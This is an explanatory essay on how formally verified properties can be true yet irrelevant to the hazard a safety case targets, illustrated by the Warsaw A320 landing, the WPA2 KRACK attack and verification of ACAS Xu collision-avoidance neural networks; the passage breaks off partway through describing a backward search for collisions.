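# When verified properties are true but irrelevant to the hazard in AI safety cases

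## Safety cases, proofs and the step between them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's project guidance, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses nearly the same definition, taken from the ministry's safety standard. Older certification methods relied more on lists of things to do. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. In a safety case, the developers have to write that reason down, where others can challenge it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form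 of safety case for AI that covers the whole system.

A safety case may include mathematical proofs as evidence. A proof can be correct and still have no bearing on the accident the case is meant to rule out. The case then has a relevance gap. Examining the parts of a safety case separately helps show how this gap arises.

### Hazard, claim, argument, evidence

A hazard is a state or event in the world that can lead to harm. Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, introduced the idea to students with a village whose only room for a soccer field is at the edge of a cliff. The hazard is a player going over the edge, and the villagers can describe it before anyone has thought of a remedy. They might bulldoze the cliff. If they build a fence instead, they need to settle how many players it must withstand, of what weight and at what speed. A small safety case for the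 fence could look like this:

```
CLAIM: No player goes over the cliff edge during a match
 |
 +-- Subclaim: The fence stops players who run into it
 |     +-- Evidence: load calculation (n players, weight w, speed s)
 |     +-- Evidence: inspection of the finished fence
 |
 +-- Subclaim: Players have no other way to the edge
       +-- Evidence: survey of the site
```

The argument consists of the steps that join the lines. Each step is a reason to accept the upper line if one accepts the lines beneath it. A step is deductive if the lower lines guarantee the upper one, and inductive if they only support it strongly. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step to be deductive, because a safety flaw can go unnoticed when the lower lines strongly suggest the upper one but don't entail it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence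 or a step. For example, boys climbing the fence to fetch lost balls would be a defeater for the second subclaim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also divide the use of evidence into two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which then supports a claim about "something useful". In their wartime example, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The count was sound, but armouring the fuselage was the wrong conclusion because the count left out planes that failed to return. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

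For a proof, the measured claim is typically that a program satisfies a specification. The useful claim is that a hazard will not occur, or will occur less often. The linking claim is that if the proved property holds, the hazard is prevented or made less likely. Safety case writers sometimes leave the linking claim out, and when they include it, they usually write it in ordinary prose.

### What formal verification establishes

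Developers of critical systems turn to proof partly because testing alone can't practically show that failures are rare enough. A catastrophic failure condition on an airliner should arise no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing, with no other grounds for confidence, would take about a billion hours of failure-free running, or some 115,000 years.

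Another approach is formal verification. Engineers write a model, which describes the system or its surroundings mathematically, and a specification, which formally states what the system must do. They then prove, nearly always with the help of software, that every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification. Unlike a test, which checks one behaviour, a proof can cover every behaviour of the model, because one short formula can cover infinitely many cases (x < y is true of infinitely many pairs of numbers).

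The result is a verified property, which is a statement about a system, or a model of it, that someone has proved under stated assumptions. Several other things have to be right before the property applies to the actual machine. In the 2010 lectures, Rushby listed a model that faithfully represents the design, a correct implementation of that design, a faithful model of the environment, and calculations free of error. A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving, such as the hardware model, the proof checker and the definitions.

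Even when all of this is in order, the specification can still be the wrong one. Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who helped develop the specification method VDM, wrote that a proof can show at most that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether that text does anything useful, he wrote in a passage that Bloomfield and Rushby quote, is "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

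Jones's remark is perhaps slightly too strong. Once somebody has written down how a machine acts on its surroundings, part of the argument from specification to usefulness can be proved too. Mathematics still cannot establish whether the written facts are true, or whether the written aim is the one people have.

### World, specification, requirement

Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out the form that such a proof has to take. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, recalled that the two had felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these questions better. Their scheme separates the machine, which developers build, from the environment, where its effects matter. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, then distinguishes:

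- R, the requirement: a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- W, the facts about the world: what is true of the environment however the machine behaves. (Jackson's own letter is E.)
- S, the specification: a condition on the events and states that machine and environment share, which the machine can meet by itself.

The specification is adequate when

W, S ⊢ R

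that is, when R follows from W and S together. Jackson insists that the deduction go through "with no further knowledge of the environment". Any other fact that a reader needs on the way from S to R is a premise that nobody has examined. A proof about a program establishes S. It leaves W exactly as well or as badly supported as before, and R depends on both.

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) do this for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer cannot detect entries, but it receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. These two facts let the developers turn the requirement about entries into a specification about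 coins, pushes and locks. A programmer could then prove that the program meets the specification without examining the turnstile. If the lock wears out, the program will still meet the specification, but visitors will be able to enter without paying.

Even the formal requirement, R, can fail to cover the loss it is meant to prevent. Jackson and Zave define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier to its final position and so gets in. Someone who jumps over the barrier has not made an entry in that sense, so R still holds even though the zoo loses the price of a ticket.

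### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and struck an embankment. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died. The official accident report, which a research group at the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, sets out the conditions under which each braking device would work:

- The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing, extend on selection if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears turn faster than 72 knots.
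- The engine reversers deploy on selection only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their primary mode, work once wheel speed at both gears exceeds 0.8 of a computed reference speed. (Elsewhere the report has 72 knots for the brakes too.)

In effect, the spoiler and reverser logic defined "on the ground" by wheel load and wheel speed. The crew could not override it.

The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, and they came in about 20 knots fast, banked slightly to the right against an expected crosswind. The tailwind was well over the aircraft's limit of 10 knots. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold, and the left gear followed nine seconds later at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of runway left. During those nine seconds the pilots tried the wheel brakes and moved the reverser levers to full, but neither worked. A load of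 12.6 tonnes would have compressed both shock absorbers, but at that speed the wings still carried too much of the aircraft's weight of almost 59 tonnes. Once the left gear was down, the spoilers were fully out in two seconds and the wheel brakes began to work after about four. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

The braking logic met its specification throughout. It was a specified design, not a formally proved one, but it is easy to see what a proof would have been worth. In terms of R, S and W:

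- R: when the aircraft is on the runway, spoilers and reversers operate as soon as the crew selects them.
- S: spoilers and reversers operate on selection when the load and wheel-speed conditions hold, and at no other time.
- W: an aircraft on the runway meets those conditions.

For nine seconds, W was false and R failed, but S was true, so a proof of S would have been correct the whole time.

The investigators found that the main cause was the crew's decision to continue a landing that they could still have abandoned. They put the design of the braking system second, as a factor that limited what the crew could do. Warsaw is therefore good evidence that a specification can hold while the requirement fails, but much weaker evidence about how far the logic was to blame for the crash. Rushby wrote in 2015 that he knew of several serious airliner incidents that investigators had traced to faulty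 requirements for systems implemented in software, but of none that they had traced to faulty software.

Interlocks of this kind exist to keep spoilers and reversers from operating in the air, and the same property is highly relevant to that hazard. Rushby used the crash in the 2010 lectures to illustrate how a design decision can itself introduce a new hazard. So it makes little sense to ask whether a verified property is relevant without naming the hazard.

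The wording of the hazard also matters. If a safety case had defined it as "the reversers stay locked although both shock absorbers are compressed", a proof of S would have ruled it out, but the aircraft would still have left the runway. A hazard therefore needs a description that does not refer to the specification.

### Two definitions of the relevance gap

Write V for the verified property and H for the hazard. In logical terms there is a relevance gap when V can hold while H occurs:

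W, V ⊬ ¬H

A reviewer needs only one credible scenario in which the property holds and the hazard still occurs, and Warsaw is one. This test is severe because hardly any single property excludes a hazard outright. Even a good fence fails it, because a determined player can climb the fence.

The second definition is a matter of degree. There is a relevance gap when

P(H | V) ≈ P(H)

so that learning that V holds leaves the probability of the hazard about where it was. P here is the degree of belief of a reviewer who has yet to see the proof but knows the rest of the case. Suppose that reviewer starts with a 2 per cent chance of the hazard over the system's life:

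```
Relevant proof:  P(H) = 0.020    P(H | V) = 0.002
Relevance gap:   P(H) = 0.020    P(H | V) = 0.020
```

The sign is "approximately equal" because almost any proof has some indirect value. For example, a team that verifies one component may well be careful with the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby ground this idea in confirmation measures, which are formulas for how far evidence E supports a claim C. One that they take from Keynes is log [P(C | E) / P(C)], which is zero when the evidence is irrelevant. In their example, a card is drawn from a deck, the evidence is that the card is an ace, and the claim is that it is red. Half of all cards and half of the aces are red, so the measure is zero.

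The same card also shows how a reader can miss a gap. Learning that the card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, raising the probability from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red. A reader who checks one step at a time finds a supported claim and then a valid deduction, but there is no evidence for the conclusion that the card is red. To prevent this, Bloomfield and Rushby require support for each part of a compound claim, here "ace" and "hearts".

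When a hazard is rare, the choice of measure matters. In the relevant case above, let C be "the hazard does not occur". Keynes's measure, in base-10 logarithms, is log (0.998 / 0.980), or about 0.008, which is barely distinguishable from irrelevance even though the risk has fallen tenfold. The measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking compares odds instead. The odds against the hazard rise from 49:1 to 499:1, and the logarithm of their ratio is about 1.0. A reviewer of a system that is already fairly safe should use odds or ask directly about H.

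### Three neighbouring faults

A proof can let a safety case down in other ways, and the remedies differ. The villagers' fence can suffer from all of them.

| Fault | What is wrong | At the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | The reasoning contains an error, so nobody has established V | The engineer made a slip in the load calculation |
| False assumption | The proof is valid but rests on something untrue of the real system | The calculation assumes posts set in concrete, and the builders used sand |
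| Partial coverage | V holds and lowers the risk, but only for some of the ways in which H comes about | A strong fence runs along half of the edge |
| Relevance gap | V holds and the linking claim fails | Engineers prove that no ball can pass through the mesh, and a running player knocks the fence flat |

Rechecking a proof will expose errors in it, but it won't reveal a relevance gap, where the proof is valid but the property it establishes is irrelevant to the hazard. Some real safety cases do contain irrelevant premises.

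The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Whether the proof about the mesh has a relevance gap or partial coverage depends on how players come to go over the cliff. If most of them are chasing lost balls, keeping the balls in removes most of the risk. If they run into the fence at speed, it removes almost none. The proof is identical in both cases, but it deserves more credit in the first.

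False assumptions are harder to separate from relevance gaps. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* suggests that the Warsaw designers may have relied implicitly on a false belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. Wheels that skid on a film of water break that rule. This explanation fits the late start of the wheel brakes better than it fits the nine seconds before, when the left gear was not yet firmly down, but it is right that something in W was untrue. The remaining question is whether to call the case a false assumption.

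A workable rule is to check whether the proof of V needs the assumption. If it does and the assumption fails, the fault is a false assumption, and V itself is in doubt. If only the step from V to the hazard needs the assumption, V still holds and the fault is a relevance gap. Warsaw is a relevance gap by this rule, because the statement that the reversers deploy only with both shock absorbers compressed does not depend on any assumption about wet runways.

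Van Lamsweerde's running example shows the same problem. A controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the controller releases the brake as its specification requires, even though nobody wants to set off.

The rule fails for vacuous properties, which hold only because their conditions never arise. In the zoo turnstile example, a proof might show that the program sounds an alarm whenever a visitor pushes the barrier while it is locked. If the proof assumes that nobody can push a locked barrier, the property holds for any program, including one with no alarm. While the lock works, the proof does nothing to keep people out. When the lock wears out, the assumption becomes false, and visitors can push through without setting off an alarm if the program has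 none.

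## Wi-Fi encryption: a handshake proved secure and an attack the proof did not cover

WPA2, the security protocol behind most Wi-Fi networks of the 2010s, had published proofs for both of its main parts, whereas the Warsaw case had a specification but no formal proof. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could still read a victim's encrypted traffic without the password or the key. Their method, which they named a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, did not refute either proof.

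The hazard is that a stranger reads what a laptop or phone sends over Wi-Fi. Many websites and apps add their own encryption. WPA2 is the only protection for traffic without it, as Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) note in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*.

### The four-way handshake

WPA2 does two jobs. A handshake gives the client (the laptop or phone) and the access point (usually a router) a fresh key, and an encryption protocol then uses that key to protect each frame, the unit in which Wi-Fi sends data. The two devices already share a master key, which on a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. From it they derive a session key for this connection alone. When nothing goes wrong, the handshake runs as follows:

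1. The access point picks a random value, ANonce, and sends it to the client with a replay counter, which helps the receiver recognise old messages.
2. The client picks its own random value, SNonce, and computes the session key as KDF(master key, ANonce, SNonce), where KDF is a key derivation function. It sends back SNonce and an integrity code that only a holder of the session key can compute.
3. The access point now has both random values, so it computes the same session key and checks the code. It replies with a group key for broadcast traffic, a higher counter and an integrity code of its own.
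4. The client checks that code, installs both keys and confirms. On receiving the confirmation, the access point installs the session key too.

Deriving a key and installing it are separate events. A device that has derived a key knows it, but only encrypts with it after installing it. Installation also sets a packet number to zero. The client raises this number by one for every frame it encrypts, and the encryption protocol uses it as a nonce, a number that must occur only once under a given key. (ANonce and SNonce are nonces as well, but the attack does not involve repeating them.)

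### What the two proofs established

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives the security proof for the handshake in IEEE 802.11i, the part of the Wi-Fi standard that defines WPA2. The proof uses Protocol Composition Logic, which allows sections of a long protocol to be proved separately and the proofs then joined. The Stanford Security Lab's project page, *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, lists two results for 802.11i. The first is authentication, which means neither device can complete the handshake with an impostor. The second is secrecy, which means even an attacker who intercepts, alters and replays handshake messages cannot learn the session key. The same project had found serious vulnerabilities in 802.11i, and the standards body adopted the suggested fixes.

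For the encryption, WPA2 networks commonly use a mode named CCM with the block cipher AES. Jonsson (2002), in *On the Security of CTR + CBC-MAC*, analysed it through a game. An attacker submits messages of their choice and gets back either real encryptions or random bits of the same length, and has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is

|P(guesses "real" when it is real) − P(guesses "real" when it is random)|

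which is zero for someone who learns nothing. Jonsson proved that, if the block cipher is sound, the advantage is at most of the order of q²/2ᵇ, where q is the number of times the block cipher runs and b is its block length in bits. AES has b = 128. After 2⁴⁰ runs, about a trillion, the figure is 2⁻⁴⁸, or roughly 4 in a million billion.

In the game, the attacker may choose the nonces, but Jonsson's definition rejects any encryption request that reuses one. Jonsson also assumed that the two parties share a randomly chosen key, and did not specify how they come to share it.

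The two results seem to fit together, since the handshake delivers a secret key and the encryption proof starts from one. The claim linking them to private Wi-Fi was informal and properly cautious. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, a separate review of the whole standard by two of the handshake researchers, He and Mitchell, concluded that 802.11i "appears to provide effective data confidentiality and integrity" when used with CCMP, the Wi-Fi protocol built on CCM.

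### Installing the same key twice

Radio messages get lost, so the standard provides for repeats. If message 4 does not arrive in time, the access point sends message 3 again in case the client missed it. The client may already have finished the handshake. If so, under the standard's state machine, the client goes back a step and installs the keys again.

Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the slides for the conference talk, shows how an attacker exploits this:

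1. The attacker gets the client and the access point onto different radio channels and relays messages between them.
2. Messages 1 to 3 pass unchanged. The client installs the session key, with the packet number at 0.
3. The attacker holds back message 4. The client considers itself connected and starts to send encrypted frames.
4. The access point, having received no confirmation, repeats message 3, and the attacker passes it on.
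5. The client installs the same session key again. The packet number returns to 0, and the next frames go out under numbers that the client has already used with that key.

Every handshake message that reaches the client is genuine and carries a valid integrity code. Some clients resist this version of the attack because the repeated message 3 is unencrypted, and they accept only encrypted messages once they have a key. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens used a power-saving feature of the protocol to get around this restriction.

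To see why a repeated packet number is so damaging, consider how CCM encrypts. It computes a string of bits, the keystream S, from the key and the nonce, and combines it with the message M by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The ciphertext is C = M ⊕ S. The same key and nonce always give the same keystream, so for two messages under one nonce

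C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ S) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

and the keystream cancels out. With single letters in their usual computer encoding:

```
Keystream S (secret)               1011 0010

First message,  "A"   0100 0001    sent as C1 = 1111 0011
Second message, "K"   0100 1011    sent as C2 = 1111 1001

C1 XOR C2                          0000 1010
... XOR "A"                        0100 1011  = "K"
```

An eavesdropper who captures C₁ and C₂ and knows that the first letter was "A" can work out the second without knowing the key. Known text is easy to find on a network because much of the traffic has a fixed format. In Vanhoef's slides, the known text comes from the handshake. The client answers the repeated message 3 with another message 4, this time encrypted, and the attacker uses that frame to recover keystream.

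How much an attacker gains depends on the encryption protocol. Under CCMP they can decrypt and replay frames but have no practical way to forge them. Under the older TKIP they can also forge frames from the victim, and under the newer GCMP they can forge frames in both directions.

The effects also varied by device. Windows and iOS rejected the repeated message 3, although the standard has clients accept it, so the attack on the four-way handshake failed there. Both were still open to a weaker attack on the separate handshake that renews the group key. The effects were worst on Linux and Android 6.0 devices with certain versions of a common Wi-Fi program, because the second installation used an all-zero key. The key from the handshake stayed secret even then, but these devices were no longer using it.

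### The premise between the proofs

The argument that WPA2 keeps traffic private needs three premises:

- V₁: An attacker cannot learn the session key, and the two devices have authenticated each other.
- V₂: Under a secret random key, encrypted frames reveal nothing about their contents as long as no packet number repeats.
- N: No device uses a packet number twice under the same key.

With H as the hazard, and leaving aside flaws in particular devices,

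V₁, V₂, N ⊢ ¬H  but  V₁, V₂ ⊬ ¬H

Changhua He and colleagues proved V₁, and Jonsson proved V₂. Jackson's scheme of world, specification and requirement is meant to expose premises like N, which was false for any client that followed the standard. Jonsson could reasonably leave N to whoever built the mode into a product. The handshake proof could not establish N either. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that its model does not define when a client installs a key.

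Cremers and colleagues give three reasons, each sufficient on its own, why the 2005 analysis could not have found the attack. It did not consider the properties of the encryption layer. It modelled only the group key's counter. It also treated each protocol as running straight from first message to last, without the backward steps through which a client resets its counters.

The two proofs fell short in different ways. V₂ remains true as a theorem because it includes the condition about packet numbers, but anyone who cited it for real Wi-Fi frames relied on a false assumption. V₁ needs no assumption about packet numbers, but it had a relevance gap in the strict, logical sense, because the session key could be perfectly secret while a stranger read the traffic. V₁ was still relevant to the probability of eavesdropping, since a handshake that leaked its key would have given eavesdroppers a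 much easier way in.

One claim in the 2005 analysis, that the group key's sequence number only ever increases, has a worse fault than irrelevance. It may be true of the model, but Cremers and colleagues found that it is false for devices that follow the standard.

### Explanations for the miss

Vanhoef's main lesson, given on one slide, was that researchers had proved the handshake secure and the encryption secure, but "The combination was not proven secure!" This is a little too sweeping. In *Ideal Key Derivation and Encryption in Simulation-based Security*, Kuesters and Tuengerthal (2010) had proved composable security properties, which are designed to hold when protocols run together, for both the four-way handshake and the CCM protocol. But according to Cremers and colleagues, no analysis before their own, by any method, was detailed enough to capture attacks like KRACK, in which a client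 installs the same key twice.

In *Falling through the KRACKs*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green agreed that people had studied the two components in isolation. Green put much of the blame on the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the standard. It worked in private meetings, made its documents hard for outside researchers to get, and gave no formal description of the handshake's state machine, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode. Green also thought that analysing the joined system was close to the limit of what people can do unaided, and called for machine-assisted proofs tied to the actual code. A commenter on the post thought instead that a proof of the whole system would have been easy if the IEEE had demanded one.

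Galois, a company that sells formal verification, defended both proofs in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*. It argued that KRACK does not invalidate them, because they do not cover the behaviour in which it appears, and that this limit was intentional. Later researchers can use a good proof to see which areas they can skip, and so where to look next. The danger comes when readers think a proof is broader than it is, and Galois blamed much of this on the field's habit of writing "we have proved this protocol secure" in abstracts and introductions.

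The 2005 abstract partly supports this. It describes the proof as holding "for a variety of failure recovery strategies", and a reader could easily assume that these cover the loss of message 4. Galois was probably wrong, though, to write that the models in the earlier proofs matched the specification as far as anyone knew, since the later analysis found that they left out steps the standard allows. A clearer abstract would have helped, but somebody would still have had to compare the model with the standard's state machine line by line.

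### Modelling installation and counters

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with the 2017 attack and argued informally that these would work. The IEEE adopted a slightly different set. The next year, Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that defeated both, and they urged others to model the protocol formally.

Cremers and colleagues did so with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols and, when a property is false, can produce an attack as a counterexample. The attacker in Tamarin controls the network and can read, block, alter and send any message. The model's seven kinds of state machine cover the four-way handshake, the group-key handshake, the generation of new group keys, and a sleep mode in which a client saves power. Any number of devices can run any number of sessions at once. The model also includes a queue, so a device can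 prepare a message and encrypt it later with whatever key it has installed by then. Building the model took about twelve person-months.

Most symbolic models of this sort assume perfect cryptography, in which an attacker without the key learns nothing from a ciphertext. Such a model cannot represent KRACK at all. Cremers and colleagues therefore added a rule: an attacker who holds two different messages encrypted under the same key and the same nonce obtains the key. Real nonce reuse usually gives away less than that, but a protocol that is safe against the stronger attacker is also safe against the weaker one. The central property, seen from the client's side, is then

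Installed(client, master key, session key) and never Revealed(master key) ⟹ never K(session key)

where K means that the attacker knows the key. In words this is almost the property of 2005, that the session key stays secret. But in the new model a client that repeats a packet number can lose its key, so nobody can prove the property without first ruling out dangerous repeats. The researchers made a familiar property relevant to the hazard by changing the model and leaving its wording nearly alone.

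The model exhibits the key reinstallation attacks when the countermeasures are removed. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with two of Vanhoef and Piessens's countermeasures in place, the master, session and group keys stay secret as long as the attacker has not obtained the relevant master keys in some other way, such as by watching a user type the password. They also proved that each completed handshake on one side corresponds to exactly one run on the other, with both devices agreeing on the keys and random values. Tamarin proved nearly all of the roughly 70 lemmas automatically in around two hours, most of which went to two lemmas stating that the client and access point do not reuse nonces.

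The analysis supports the first countermeasure more strongly than the second. The first forbids a client to reset the packet number of a key it is currently using, and without it the secrecy of the session key fails. The second has the client delete its group key before entering sleep mode, to stop an attacker from making it install an old group key and accept replayed broadcasts. Such replays violate none of the properties in the analysis, and Cremers and colleagues say they neither proved them impossible nor found a way to carry them out. Someone concerned about replayed broadcasts therefore cannot tell from the proofs of secrecy and authentication whether such replays are possible.

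The model assumes, among other things, that a single session never runs the four-way handshake and the group-key handshake in parallel, and Cremers and colleagues support this assumption with passages from the standard. They also exclude side channels, the rest of the Wi-Fi standard and the behaviour of individual products. One such product flaw, Kr00k, was already public when their paper appeared in 2020. Some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending leftover frames after a client had disconnected, and attackers could read some of those frames. Cremers and colleagues are right that Kr00k does not invalidate their results, which concern the design of the protocol. A safety case for a phone with such a chip would still need separate evidence about the chip.

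## Aircraft collision avoidance: properties of one decision and safety over a whole encounter

An aircraft collision avoidance system issues a new instruction every second, and whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence. Properties proved of single instructions can therefore hold even when the system is unsafe over a whole encounter. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved such properties for an early neural-network version of one system, ACAS Xu. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found encounters in which the same networks steer an aircraft into a near collision.

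### The ACAS Xu prototype

ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's newer family of collision avoidance systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises the remote pilot of its own aircraft, the ownship. It can issue five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left or strong right at 3 degrees per second.

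The designers first used dynamic programming to build a large table that scores each advisory in each situation by where it could lead. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million situations and five scores for each. Even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180, the table took up more than 2 GB. Older certified flight computers have room for perhaps 120 MB. A single neural network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 MB but ran 50 times more slowly. The researchers therefore replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, written τ).

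Each small network takes five numbers and returns a score for each advisory:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks did about as well as the table, with 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47 for the table. But a network can behave oddly in situations that fall between the simulated ones, so the researchers suggested formal proof as a further check.

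### Ten properties of a single advisory

Katz and colleagues had built a solver, also named Reluplex, and tried it on a set of 45 such networks with 300 internal units each. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Angles are in radians, so ψ close to 3.14 means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. Three of the ten properties are:

- **φ₂.** If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, clear of conflict is never the worst advisory.
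  ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ clear of conflict does not have the highest score.
- **φ₃.** If the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network does not output clear of conflict.
  1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.
- **φ₄.** The same holds if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the ownship.
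  1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 ⟹ clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.

The solver proved φ₃ and φ₄ for all 42 networks to which they applied. It refuted φ₂ for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure of φ₈, which concerns what should follow a weak left turn when vertical separation is large, was more useful. The check found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

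### How the solver splits the cases

To prove φ₃, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets all the conditions but still gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Most of the network is linear arithmetic, which the standard simplex method handles well. The difficulty comes from the 300 ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). Each unit is either active, when x is at least 0 and the output is x, or inactive, when x is at most 0 and the output is 0. With every unit fixed as active or inactive, only linear arithmetic would remain, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

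Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

1. It treats the input and output of each unit as two separate variables, and at first ignores the link between them.
2. It uses simplex to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. Where a unit's output is not max(0, input), it changes one of the two and then repairs any linear constraint that this upsets.
4. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and another where it is inactive.
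5. In each case it works out tighter limits on the other variables. These often settle the state of other units without a further split. If the limits contradict each other, the case is impossible and the solver drops it.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it rules out every case, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

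A tiny network from the paper, with one input x and two units, shows a split. Its output is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose the property to prove is that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1:

```
Search for:  -1 <= x <= 1  and  y > 1

Case 1, first unit active:     x >= 0, so the first unit gives x
                               -x <= 0, so the second gives 0
                               y = x <= 1     impossible

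Case 2, first unit inactive:   x <= 0, so the first unit gives 0
                               -x >= 0, so the second gives -x
                               y = -x <= 1    impossible
```

Two units allow four combinations, but one split is enough, because fixing the first unit also fixes the second. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the aircraft networks, where splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. The proofs of φ₃ took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours in total. (The solver used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle spoil a proof.)

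### The hazard over an encounter

The hazard is a near mid-air collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. ACAS Xu starts to act when the intruder is 60,760 feet away, so an encounter can involve a hundred or more advisories. Each one changes where the ownship goes, which changes the next input, and it also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. Write sₜ for the positions, headings and speeds at second t, aₜ for the advisory, N for the networks and f for the laws of flight:

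aₜ = N(sₜ, aₜ₋₁)  and  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The hazard occurs if any sₜ in the sequence is a near collision. A property such as φ₃ restricts aₜ for some values of sₜ but does not involve f. In Jackson's scheme, f belongs to W, the facts about the world, and one cannot derive the requirement from the specification without f.

Learning that φ₃ holds gives general reassurance that the network is not behaving absurdly, but otherwise barely changes the probability of the hazard. Under its conditions the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship at most about 30 feet sideways in that time. With the largest offsets that the conditions allow, the aircraft still pass within 200 feet of each other horizontally. If they are at the same altitude, no advisory from the network can prevent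 a near mid-air collision. If they are at least five seconds from reaching the same altitude, they will pass each other before they reach it.

Property φ₄ is more relevant to collisions. It covers cases where the ownship is overtaking another aircraft at 200 to 500 feet per second and will come within 500 feet of it in 2 to 6.5 seconds. A strong turn held for several seconds would avoid some of these collisions. But φ₄ only requires some turn at a given moment, so a network that alternated between left and right every second would satisfy it while the aircraft flew almost straight.

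### Working backwards from a collision

Verification that includes the laws of flight is called closed-loop, because each output of the networks affects their next input. Bak and Tran set out to prove closed-loop safety over the full range of speeds and angles for which the networks had been trained. They analysed a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. This way they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs and never had to reason about individual units. The method starts from the collision:

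1. List every way of being in a near collision, and divide these states into small boxes. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there were 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box and the advisory that led into it, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that earlier set. Keep only those where a network really would have issued that advisory.
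4. Repeat from the points that remain. If none remain, nothing leads to that box. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from ordinary flight to a near collision.
5. Replay that path in the original system, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, make the grid finer and try again.

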